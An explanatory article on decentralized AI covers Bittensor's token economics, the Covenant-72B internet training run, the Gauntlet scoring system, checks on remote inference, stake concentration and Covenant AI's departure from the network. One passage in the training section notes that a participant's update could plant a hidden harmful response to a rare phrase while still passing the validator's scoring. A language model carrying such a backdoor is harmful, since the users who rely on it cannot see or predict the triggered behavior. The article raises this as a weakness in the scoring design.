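# Decentralized AI (DeAI): training, running and owning AI models through crypto networks

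## What decentralized AI promises

In decentralized AI (DeAI), many parties, rather than one company, share the ownership or control of AI models, or the work of training and running them. Most projects that use the name coordinate these parties through a blockchain and pay them in a crypto token. The best-known is Bittensor, a network that started in 2021 and pays in a token called TAO.

Researchers disagree on whether the blockchain is essential. Singh, Lu and colleagues, in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, a paper from the MIT Media Lab, mean something broad: parties that hold different assets, such as data or computing power, work together without a central overseer. Blockchains are one ingredient among several for them. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of the industry, build the blockchain into the definition. (Three of the survey's authors work at FLock.io, one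 of the projects it covers, so it is not quite an outsider's view.)

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain under common rules and that no single operator is meant to control. Transactions are grouped into blocks, each carrying a cryptographic fingerprint of the block before it. Altering an old entry changes its block's fingerprint and breaks every later link, so the other computers can reject the altered copy. A token is a tradable unit on such a ledger, and projects use tokens to pay people, give them votes, or both. Holders who stake their tokens in a network lock them up and can't sell them for a while. In return, they get influence over the network and a share of its rewards.

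A trained model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Training means adjusting those numbers, which is slow and expensive. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can do inference without asking permission, so it matters who holds a copy. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions.

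Wang and colleagues warn that AI workloads could overwhelm a blockchain. In practice, ordinary graphics chips do the AI work off the blockchain, which mostly records who took part and what they earned.

### The pitch

Supporters of decentralized AI worry that too few people control the technology. Singh and colleagues write that a few large organizations hold the data and the computing power, so a small group of people ends up deploying AI for the rest of the world. Meanwhile, hospitals and research labs hold records they can't safely pool, and people whose work went into training data are suing over it. Jacob Steeves, the former Google engineer who founded Bittensor, fears a more extreme outcome. In an interview for *VCs are pouring hundreds of millions of dollars into Bittensor* (Schwartz, 2024), he dismissed the fear of machines taking over. He warned instead of "the Elysium outcome",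 named after the film in which a rich few live in orbit above a ruined Earth, where AI companies would hold so much power that everyone else would in effect be their slaves.

The proposed remedy borrows from Bitcoin, which pays strangers in new coins for running the computers that process its transactions. Steeves argues that those payments built a bigger supercomputer than any government or corporation could, and that similar payments can build an AI. Olaf Carlson-Wee, whose venture firm Polychain incubated Bittensor, calls the intended product "an open-source and public artificial intelligence". Barry Silbert, the founder of the crypto conglomerate Digital Currency Group (DCG), compares it with the web, which replaced the walled-off online services of the early 1990s. When he launched Yuma, a DCG subsidiary that builds on Bittensor, he promised "the decentralized ownership of intelligence",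 as Roberts (2024) reported in *Bitcoin billionaire Barry Silbert talks about his next big bet*.

The Bitcoin analogy is weak on verification. Bitcoin's computers all work on one kind of puzzle, and anybody can check an answer almost instantly. Checking that a stranger trained a model honestly, or gave a good answer to an open question, is far harder. Singh and colleagues, who want decentralized AI to succeed, list verification among five problems still to solve, along with privacy, incentives, coordination and usable interfaces. Some of these look hard to solve. A hospital won't show its data before a buyer pays, because data is so easy to copy, and the buyer won't pay for data it hasn't inspected. Computing on data that many owners have each encrypted with their own key remains, in the paper's words, "practically infeasible".

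Roberts also argues that OpenAI and Google can buy enormous numbers of chips and put them in one building, which a scattered network will struggle to match. Supporters such as Matt and Lex, who write the Fintech Blueprint newsletter, now respond by pointing to Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that a group on Bittensor trained using only token incentives.

### Four claims under one label

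The word "decentralized" covers at least four claims, and a project can fulfill one without fulfilling the others. Each claim needs a different test.

1. Many parties supply the computing. Who owns the machines, and would the work go on if the largest supplier left?
2. Anyone may join, which the industry calls permissionless. Does somebody keep an approved list, and how much hardware or stake does a newcomer need?
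3. Contributors own the result. What exactly do they hold: the weights, a legal claim on revenue, a vote, or only a token they can sell?
4. No one party controls the rules. Who can change the software or the payment formula, and who can halt the network?

Ten hospitals could train a diagnostic model by federated learning, a method Wang and colleagues describe. Each hospital would train on its own patients' records, on its own computers, and send only the resulting model changes to a central server, which would combine them. The project would pass the check on computing, because many parties supply it, but it would fail the other three if the company running the server picks the hospitals, keeps the finished model and sets the terms.

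The survey's table of 47 projects includes Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on scattered computers. In the April 2025 version, Wang and colleagues credit it with none of the blockchain functions they look for, give it no mark for decentralization, and enter "Centralized Server" where other projects have a security mechanism. These ratings may reflect the survey's blockchain-based criteria more than the company's engineering. Still, most of the other projects, including Bittensor, get only a partial mark for decentralization.

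### Origins

Sharing computation among strangers is older than crypto. Volunteer projects such as SETI@home and Folding@home spread scientific calculations over home computers, with no pay and, as Singh and colleagues note, no sophisticated way to verify the work. The first crypto-AI networks added tokens. Numerai, a hedge fund that rewards outside data scientists for predictions, and SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services, both issued theirs in 2017. Ocean built a market for data, and Fetch.AI built a network for software agents. Steeves traces his idea for Bittensor to 2015, when he was studying Bitcoin. Polychain incubated the project in 2019, and the network went live in 2021, before ChatGPT made generative AI famous. Many crypto projects give tokens to insiders before launch. Schwartz reports that Bittensor followed Bitcoin's stricter approach, in which participants could earn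 new tokens, called TAO, only by mining, which here means doing the network's work. By April 2024, Bittensor had 32 subnets, each a separate market for its own task, from storing data to predicting the S&P 500.

TAO's price rose more than 1,000% in less than a year, bringing the token's total value to about $3.7 billion in April 2024, and some people on X called it a memecoin riding the AI craze. In late March 2024, three of the biggest crypto-AI projects, SingularityNET, Fetch.AI and Ocean, announced a plan to merge their tokens. Venture firms had also invested. According to Schwartz's sources, Polychain held around $200 million of TAO, DCG $100 million and dao5, another crypto fund, $50 million. Enthusiasm has been uneven since then. Weiss (2025), in *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer*, gives a total value of $2.7 billion in December 2025, with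 TAO at $272. The Block reported that TAO had fallen to between $150 and $200 by early February 2026, during a wider crypto sell-off. The price seems to follow crypto market sentiment at least as much as anything the network produces, so it is weak evidence for or against the technology.

### Selling it to investors

Silbert's companies have done much of the promotion of decentralized AI. In 2024, he told Roberts that Yuma would play down the crypto side because "blockchain scares people away". In September 2025, he told a conference audience that the convergence of AI and crypto would be crypto's next big wave, according to Fortune (2025). The following month he opened an asset manager, which Bloomberg's *Crypto Kingpin Silbert Launches AI-Crypto Asset Manager* (2025) said "has all the buzzwords".

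The new business, Yuma Asset Management, began with $10 million from DCG and two funds for institutions and wealthy individuals. One fund holds the tokens of all active subnets in proportion to their market value, and the other holds only the largest. Yuma likened them to the NASDAQ Composite and the Dow Jones Industrial Average. The comparison is generous, because a share in a Dow company is a legal claim on a business. Yuma's own risk disclosure, the most important part of the announcement for the ownership check, states that subnet tokens "do not represent ownership in a legal entity".

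Grayscale, another seller of crypto funds, similarly writes in *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving* of a growing need for alternatives that allow "open ownership and participation in AI development". In another note, Grayscale puts the 2024 market for centralized AI at $215 billion and for decentralized AI at $19 billion, and treats the gap as room to grow, though it could just as well reflect what customers want. Weiss describes Grayscale as a DCG subsidiary, so the firm publishing this research, the firm running the subnet funds and one of the large holders of TAO all belong to the same group. Silbert has also written that subnet tokens are "functioning as market validation" for what the subnets produce. This is partly circular, because money flowing into the funds helps push up the token prices that are supposed to provide the validation.

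The Grayscale note with the market figures also argues that governments may come to restrict who can build or use AI, while Bittensor requires no permission. Events in June 2026 seemed to support this argument. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the order to the Commerce Department. The government relaxed the restrictions at the end of the month, and Fable 5 was back worldwide by July 1, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

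One letter to one company switched off a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use. This was strong advertising for decentralized AI, but it supports only part of the sellers' pitch. Anthropic's other models stayed up throughout. Somebody who fears losing access can download a model with open weights without needing any token. A share in a fund of subnet tokens gives its holder exposure to the tokens' prices, but no model to use when the next order arrives.

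In October 2026 Grayscale began offering its AI and other crypto funds through the investment platform Republic, with a minimum investment of $2,500, according to CoinGape's *Grayscale Partners With Republic to Expand Access to DeFi and AI Crypto* (2026). The offer is open only to accredited investors, broadly people who meet official tests of wealth or expertise.

### The link with d/acc

A second group of decentralized AI's backers cares more about where technology is heading than about financial returns. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that was gaining followers in 2023, holds that technological progress does so much good that people should speed it up. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain, offered a different view in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shares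 much of the accelerationists' impatience, particularly with regulators who delay drugs and vaccines. But he thinks direction matters as well as speed, and that pursuing profit won't by itself lead technology in the right direction.

Buterin named his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential, and by January 2025 he was expanding the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", according to the Civic Tech Field Guide. *My techno-optimism* argues that some technologies make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to protect them, and that society should push the protective ones ahead, especially those that work without a powerful central authority. Faster vaccines, for instance, reduce the need to police people who spread disease. e/acc does not set this priority. Taking military technology as his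 test case, Buterin argues that supporting it without reservation means betting that the strongest country will reliably be in the right. He is just as uneasy about plans to save the world that give a small group "extreme and opaque power".

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, admired Vitalik Buterin's essay. But if profit won't steer technology well, the way markets reward it has to change, and Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin doesn't really specify how. A token network could be one such change, since its designers choose what it pays for, though they may not choose defensive technology.

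Supporters of the two causes met publicly at Devcon, the Ethereum conference, in Bangkok in November 2024. Buterin and several others organized a day on d/acc there, and Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day* lists decentralized AI as a theme alongside pandemic prevention, longevity and physical resilience. Emad Mostaque, the former head of the image-generation company Stability AI, gave a short talk, *Open + Decentralized AI* (2024). The founder of Prime Intellect gave another, *A d/acc vision for decentralized ai*, although his company is the one that Wang and colleagues later listed with a centralized server. More d/acc Day events followed in 2025. At one in Berkeley, a lawyer from the Decentralized AI Society, an industry group, moderated a panel with Buterin on responsible decentralized AI, according to Sandbox Labs AI's *Building Responsible Decentralized AI* (2025).

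A place on the program is not an endorsement of every project that uses the name. A network that trains powerful general-purpose models on strangers' computers may well fit the "decentralization" in d/acc, but whether it fits "defense" depends on what the models can do and who ends up using them.

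## Training and running a model on strangers' computers

In each step of training, every machine processes a batch of text and computes a gradient, a list of the adjustments to the weights that would have made the model predict that text better. The machines average their gradients before starting the next step. Fast cables make this quick inside a data center, but it is far too slow over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, would have taken about 5,000 years to train this way.

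Besides slow links, an open network has the problem that nobody vets its participants. A participant might submit noise, copy another's work or try to damage the model, and payment gives people a reason to fake effort.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe the most ambitious attempt to deal with both problems, a model of the same name. Their company, Covenant AI, trained it on one of Bittensor's subnets but has since left the network. The model has 72 billion parameters, or weights, and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, here meaning words or pieces of words. Each participant, or peer, held a full copy of the model. A method called SparseLoCo reduced the amount of data peers had to send, and a scoring system called Gauntlet determined whose work counted.

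### One round of training

Call the shared weights at the start of a round θ. Each peer r then does the following:

1. It trains alone for 30 steps on its own share of the text and arrives at new weights θᵣ. The total change, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ, is its pseudo-gradient.
2. It adds whatever it left unsent in earlier rounds, eᵣ, after shrinking that by a factor β = 0.95. From every block of 4,096 values it keeps the 64 largest, ignoring sign, and rounds each to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. The result is sᵣ = Q(Top-64(βeᵣ + Δᵣ)), where Q is the rounding.
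3. It stores the remainder for next time: eᵣ ← βeᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ.
4. It uploads sᵣ. A validator, a Bittensor participant who scores the others' work, picks up to 20 of the uploads. Every peer downloads those and applies their average: θ ← θ − α × (1/R) × Σsᵣ, where R is the number picked and α is a step size, set to 1 for most of the run.

The third step makes it tolerable to throw away 98% of the values. Suppose a weight needs to move by 1 every round, while others in its block need to move further. The peer stores the 1 instead of sending it, and the stored amount grows to 1.95 in the next round and 2.85 in the one after, until it is large enough to send.

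Each value the peer keeps takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position in the block, so a block takes 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits. Uncompressed, it would take 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, about 146 times as much. For the whole model, compression cuts the upload from 288 GB to about 2 GB, which takes under 3 minutes instead of 6.4 hours on a 100-megabit line. Peers also exchange updates only once every 30 steps, which cuts total traffic by another factor of 30.

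The drop in quality seems small, at least in small models. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained 512-million-parameter models with eight workers and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 when workers sent 3.12% of the values and 2.79 when they sent 0.78%. Covenant-72B's setting, 1.56%, lies between the two. Nobody has trained a second 72-billion-parameter model the ordinary way on the same data, so the drop at full size is unknown.

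Each peer also has to download the others' updates, which total nearly 40 GB a round when 20 peers contribute, more than it uploads. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, after 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. They say each peer's connection was limited to 110 "Mb/s" up and 500 down. If those are megabits, the upload alone would take more than two minutes. The 70-second average is plausible only if they are megabytes, which are eight times as large, and in that case a peer needs around 4 gigabits per second of download capacity, which few homes have.

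### Catching fakes and copies

Gauntlet is older than Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, first used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The idea is to judge an update by what it does. The validator takes the current model, applies one peer's update to it, and measures how far the loss falls on a sample of text D:

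LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − cΔ, D)

Here L is the loss and c is a small step size. The score is positive if the update is useful and negative if it is garbage. Raw scores vary a lot from round to round, and the validator has time to test only a few peers per round (five in the first run). It therefore ranks the tested peers against each other and keeps a running rating for each, similar to a chess rating.

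This alone wouldn't stop copying, because a stolen update lowers the loss as much as the original does. The validator therefore assigns each peer its own slice of text every round and computes the score twice, once on that slice and once on random text. Training on a passage improves a model's predictions slightly more on that passage than on other text, so an honest peer usually scores higher on its own slice. A copier's update was trained on someone else's slice, so its two scores differ only by chance. The validator keeps a running average of these comparisons, counting +1 when the score is higher on the assigned slice and −1 when it is lower. Over many rounds, an honest peer's average becomes clearly positive, while a copier's stays near zero. The final score is this average multiplied by the rating, so a copier's final score is close to zero even if the stolen update was good.

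The validator runs checks that need less computation on more of the peers. They test whether an update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether a few sampled weights match the validator's copy. In the first run, each failure cut the peer's running average by a quarter.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in the design. The first is that one enormous update could do damage before its sender loses standing. They addressed this for Covenant-72B by rescaling every update relative to the median size. The second is malicious behavior that the scoring doesn't detect, and I see no easy fix for that in the design.

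An update could make the model better at predicting ordinary text while also planting a hidden behavior, such as a harmful response to a rare phrase. The update would score well because the validator measures only how well the model predicts text.

Open entry also drew fewer participants than the publicity suggests. In an average round, 24.4 peers submitted work and the validator used 16.9 of them. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports "more than 70 independent miners". Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 registrations whose updates went into the model, but that total covers the whole run. One operator can also hold several registrations, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent miners.

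### How good is the model?

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two earlier models trained over the internet, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience, both of which only approved participants could help train. They also compared it with two models trained in ordinary data centers, LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, ARC-Challenge covers school science, and the other two tests in the table measure everyday reasoning.

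| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10B | 40B | 72B | 65B | 70B |
| Training tokens | 1T | 1.2T | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T |
| Trained over | Internet | Internet | Internet | Data center | Data center |
| Open entry | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
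| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B scores much higher than the earlier internet-trained models. MMLU questions have four options, so Consilience's 24.2 is about what guessing would produce. Covenant-72B was trained on about half as much text as LLaMA-2-70B, and it scores slightly higher on MMLU but lower on the other three tests in the table. The two models' training data also differed in content, so the table can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, but it does show that the method can produce a working model of this size.

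However, LLaMA-2 came out in July 2023. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes the Import AI newsletter, thought that people would have enjoyed Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026" (Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*).

The open-weight models of late 2026 can take in far more text than Covenant-72B, which trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, later extended to 8,192 through fine-tuning. In August, Chutes (2026), a Bittensor subnet that sells inference, was offering DeepSeek V4 Flash, which can take in a million tokens.

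The comparison is similar for compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, which for Covenant-72B is 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³. In August 2026 a team of about ten people began training Marin, an open model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. Its target is 18 trillion tokens (Hall 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Counting only the active parameters, Marin would need about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times Covenant-72B's total, and it isn't a leading commercial model either.

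### What stayed central, and what it cost

Anyone could join the run without approval, but several parts of it depended on a single party. The validator chose which updates entered the model. In the first version of Gauntlet, the validator with the most stake also supplied the official list of top peers and the saved copies that newcomers started from. All updates traveled through storage that peers rented from Cloudflare, an American internet company, so an outage or policy change there could have stopped the run. Covenant AI's researchers extended the training schedule when fewer peers than expected turned up, lowered α to 0.65 when progress stalled, and did the final fine-tuning themselves.

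Each peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*. Cruz calls the run permissionless "in the protocol sense but emphatically not in the participation sense". That criticism is fair, though Cruz works on a rival Bittensor subnet. At the reported batch sizes and round times, the run needed about 81 days of continuous training. Renting machines for an average of 24.4 peers for that long would cost roughly $2.4 million, nearly a third of it for peers whose updates the validator didn't use.

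The alternative is to split the model itself, so that each machine holds only a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. Much smaller machines can then take part, but they have to exchange data constantly. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model this way on 500 billion tokens. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and they joined and left throughout (669 arrivals and 607 departures). For each unit of computing power, the system did 63% as much training as a data center would.

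Avraham and colleagues also say that no single party ever holds the full weights, which would give contributors something to own jointly. But their company, Pluralis, runs both the service that admits newcomers and the one that saves copies of the model, and anyone with saved copies of every part can put the model together.

### How far can this scale?

Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest training run over the internet by compute. Cruz claims that Orion-100B, which has more parameters, is the largest run, but it stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, so it used less than 1/700 of Covenant-72B's compute. It also ran on 48 rented chips in five American data centers and was not open for anyone to join.

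In April 2026 BlockEden.xyz reported plans for a trillion-parameter run on Covenant AI's old subnet, but the model the subnet produced that summer, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has 8.6 billion parameters despite its name. It scores 75.3 on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B. The score is hard to interpret because Dendrite Holdings doesn't identify the training data or say whether anyone checked it for test questions. Each miner trained a competing model privately instead of pooling work with the others, and a new model replaced the current one only if it predicted text better by a statistically clear margin. After 2,163 of these comparisons, the current model had changed 203 times.

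A December 2025 analysis by Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI gave for those runs, so it didn't close the gap. But the compute used in internet runs had been growing about 20 times a year, compared with 5 times for frontier models. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

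Epoch AI thinks bandwidth probably won't be what limits decentralized training networks, because developers have yet to combine many of the known ways of saving it. Attracting enough machines is the harder problem. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have trained a model of roughly GPT-4's scale in 100 days. Bitcoin's infrastructure is worth about $30 billion, enough to build a site that could train a frontier model. Epoch AI uses these two precedents to estimate that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and concludes that they are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. This matters for laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute.

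Two details make me think the estimate is, if anything, generous.

Epoch AI puts Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, but the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues published imply about 7 × 10¹⁶, less than a tenth of that. Adding machines also brings diminishing returns. With DiLoCo, the method SparseLoCo builds on, going from one group of machines to eight wastes about a third of the compute. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that training with 10,000 groups would take six times as much compute as training in a data center.

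### Checking what a remote machine ran

Running a finished model over a network is much easier than training one because a single operator can hold the whole model and answer requests alone. Chutes runs models this way on a large scale. TAO Daily's *How a Handful of Idealists Built the World's Largest Open-Source Inference Provider*, a promotional article, ranks it first among providers of open models by daily volume on OpenRouter, a marketplace for inference.

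A seller can secretly replace the promised model with a smaller one, or with a copy whose weights are coarsely rounded, and keep the savings. The answers will still look plausible. Buyers have three ways to check that the promised model produced an answer, but none can show that the answer is true.

The simplest check is to repeat a random sample of requests on a trusted copy of the model. Suppose a seller cheats on one answer in ten and the buyer rechecks one in a hundred. Each answer then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the seller, so the chance of cheating undetected through 5,000 answers is less than 1%. The rechecks add about 1% to the computing. Because different chips round numbers slightly differently, an honest rerun may not match word for word, so the checker has to compare the probabilities the model assigns to each word. The method also requires access to the model's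 weights. It catches cheating only after the fact, so it works best when the seller has something to lose, such as a deposit.

Trusted hardware offers a check on every answer. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip uses a key from the manufacturer to sign a fingerprint of the software it loaded, and the buyer compares this with the fingerprint of the promised model and code. Chutes says it serves every model this way and encrypts the buyer's prompts. In August 2026 it charged $0.44 per million tokens of input and $1.32 per million of output for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the protection is evidently cheap enough for an ordinary commercial service. The buyer still has to trust the chipmaker, and trust that a stranger with physical possession of the machine can't break the seal.

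Cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The seller publishes a fingerprint of the weights and attaches to each answer a short mathematical proof that those weights produced it. The buyer can verify the proof without rerunning the model or seeing the weights. Generating the proof takes extra computation, which the seller has to do. In January 2024, Buterin put the overhead at less than 4 times for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's arithmetic, but around 200 times for the remaining operations in the best implementations of the day. Those figures are nearly three years old, and he expected research to bring them down. If the 200-fold overhead applied to the whole computation, a million tokens of output that Chutes sells for $1.32 would cost about $264.

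## Paying contributors and finding out who is in control

Proofs with that much overhead are impractical for most work, and many tasks have no single right answer to prove. Bittensor instead bases pay mostly on opinion. In each subnet, miners do the work, validators score it, and a formula called Yuma Consensus converts the scores into pay.

### From scores to pay

Each subnet pays its participants in its own token, called alpha, about every 72 minutes by default. Participants can exchange alpha for TAO. Bittensor's *Emissions* gives the standard split of new alpha as 41% for miners, 41% for validators and the people who stake with them, and 18% for the subnet's owner, who writes its rules. Since October 2026, owners have been able to change this split once a week. They can take up to 33% but must leave at least 33% for the miners, according to Bittensor's *Releases*.

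A validator could cheat by giving top scores to miners it secretly runs. Yuma Consensus limits the damage by putting a ceiling on each miner's score. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* defines the ceiling for miner j, written W̄ⱼ, as the largest value w that satisfies

Σ Sᵢ ≥ κ, summing over the validators whose score Wᵢⱼ is at least w

Here Sᵢ is validator i's share of the stake, Wᵢⱼ is its score for miner j, and κ is normally 0.5. In words, the ceiling is the highest score that validators with half the stake will support. (Bittensor calls the scores "weights", but they have nothing to do with a model's weights.) The formula lowers every score above the ceiling to the ceiling, leaves the other scores alone, and adds them up in proportion to stake:

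Rⱼ = Σ Sᵢ × min(Wᵢⱼ, W̄ⱼ)

A miner's pay is its total, Rⱼ, as a share of all the miners' totals.

Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3. Only 40% of the stake supports a score above 0.3, so the ceiling is 0.3. This lowers the miner's stake-weighted total from 0.50 to 0.30, the same as if the first validator had also given 0.3. A validator with 60% of the stake would set the ceiling alone.

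| Stakes | Scores | Ceiling | Miner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 35 / 25 | 0.8 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 60 / 25 / 15 | 0.8 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 60 / 25 / 15 | 0.1 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

A validator with more than half the stake sets every miner's ceiling alone. The other validators can lower a miner's total below that ceiling but can't raise it above. In the second row, for example, the total is 0.60 instead of 0.80. If the majority validator gives its whole score to one miner and zero to the rest, every other miner's total is zero and that one miner collects all of the miners' pay, however the other validators score.

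Validators earn their share by backing miners who do well. Each validator builds up a "bond" with a miner, based on its stake and the score it gave, minus most or all of any excess over the ceiling. The bond updates slowly (10% new, 90% old), so a validator who spots a good miner early earns more once the others agree, but nothing extra if the majority never does. Rewarding agreement also makes it attractive to copy other validators' scores and earn money without doing any checking.

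Bittensor claims that the system "guarantees long-term network honesty" if honest validators hold most of the stake. In its own simulations with 60% of the stake in honest hands, the honest side kept its share only if honest miners also supplied enough of the useful work. They had to supply 60% of it when validators agreed perfectly, and 73% when scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 40% of the average. The protection is therefore weakest for tasks where quality is subjective, which are the tasks Yuma Consensus was meant for.

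### What dynamic TAO changed

Until February 2025, the validators with the most stake also decided how new TAO was divided between subnets. Older Bittensor documentation describes a "root network" in which the 64 largest validators scored each subnet, and those scores set its share.

An upgrade called dynamic TAO replaced their vote with a market. It gave each subnet its own token, called alpha, and a pool where anyone can swap TAO for alpha or back. Buying alpha raises its price, and a moving average of that price now determines how much new TAO goes into the subnet's pool. The whole network creates 0.5 TAO every 12 seconds, or about 3,600 a day, which is half the rate before December 2025.

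Since July 2026 a further formula has favored the leading subnets. It multiplies a subnet's share s by

1 / (1 + (θ/s)³)

where θ is by default the share of the subnet in 32nd place. A subnet with twice that share keeps 89% of its claim, the 32nd keeps half, and one with half that share keeps 11%. The network then rescales the results so that they add up to the full amount.

Under Dynamic TAO, token trading sets each subnet's income, a decision previously made by 64 validators. This is more open, but a rich holder can now raise or lower a subnet's income by buying or selling its tokens. The moving average slows this effect, especially for new subnets, but doesn't prevent it. The formula also doesn't account for the quality of a subnet's work.

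### How few wallets hold a majority

The ceiling protects a subnet only if no small group holds half the stake. Lui and Sun (2025) tested this in *Bittensor Protocol*, using 6.7 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering all 64 subnets then active. They work at FLock.io, another DeAI project. A wallet in their data is a blockchain account, and one person can have several.

In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. The top 1% held less than half in only three subnets. In over half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held enough stake to form a majority, which is only a few accounts in a subnet with a few hundred wallets. Among validators alone, the top 1% still held a median of 66%, so the concentration isn't only a result of counting miners, who own most of the wallets. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated. Validators have somewhat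 less control than these figures suggest, because their stake includes tokens that other people have delegated to them and can move.

Lui and Sun also report that miners' pay followed stake more closely than performance. Their pay correlated with stake at 0.50 to 0.80 in most subnets, and with performance at 0.10 to 0.30. Validators' pay correlated with stake at 0.80 to 0.95, which is unsurprising because the bond formula multiplies by stake.

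The finding about miners is less well supported than the one about concentration. Lui and Sun measured a miner's performance by "trust", which Bittensor defines as the miner's total score after the ceiling is applied divided by its total score before. If every validator gives a miner a score of 0.01, nothing gets cut, so the miner has perfect trust and almost no pay. Trust measures whether validators agree about a miner, so it would predict pay poorly even in a network that paid strictly for quality. A miner's own stake isn't in the pay formula, and it may correlate with pay because miners who earn well and keep their tokens end up with more stake.

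These data all predate dynamic TAO, which Lui and Sun expected to change the situation considerably. A validator's influence on a subnet now depends on the amount of the subnet's own alpha staked with it, plus 0.18 for each TAO it has on root, so a large TAO holder no longer automatically gets the same power on every subnet. Because the ledger is public, anyone can repeat the basic test on a subnet by listing its validators by stake and counting how many it takes to reach half of the total.

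Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, this raised the number of wallets needed for a majority. But a large holder could respond by spreading tokens over more wallets, which would be hard to detect in a network whose participants are anonymous.

### Covenant AI leaves

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor, a few weeks after its model Covenant-72B had made the network briefly famous. Its founder, Sam Dare, wrote that the network's central promise, that no single entity controls it, "is a lie". Upgrades to Bittensor need the approval of a three-person body called the triumvirate. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare said that Jacob Steeves, the co-founder, effectively controlled this body and made changes whenever he liked. He also accused Steeves of suspending emissions to Covenant's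 three subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own channels, deprecating its infrastructure, and timing token sales to cause harm. Bittensor's token, TAO, fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

Steeves wrote the next day, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," as quoted in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He had sold some of his alpha in the three subnets because, he said, they weren't running and were burning nearly all of their miners' pay. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily removing Dare's ability to delete posts, but said the posts were honest criticism and that he had later restored the ability. He didn't respond to the charge that he controlled the triumvirate.

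Steeves's and Dare's accounts of emissions are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. Under dynamic TAO, a big sale lowers a subnet's price and, after a delay, its income. Steeves could have caused this with a large holding and no special privilege. Dare could still have felt punished, and nothing published settles what Steeves intended.

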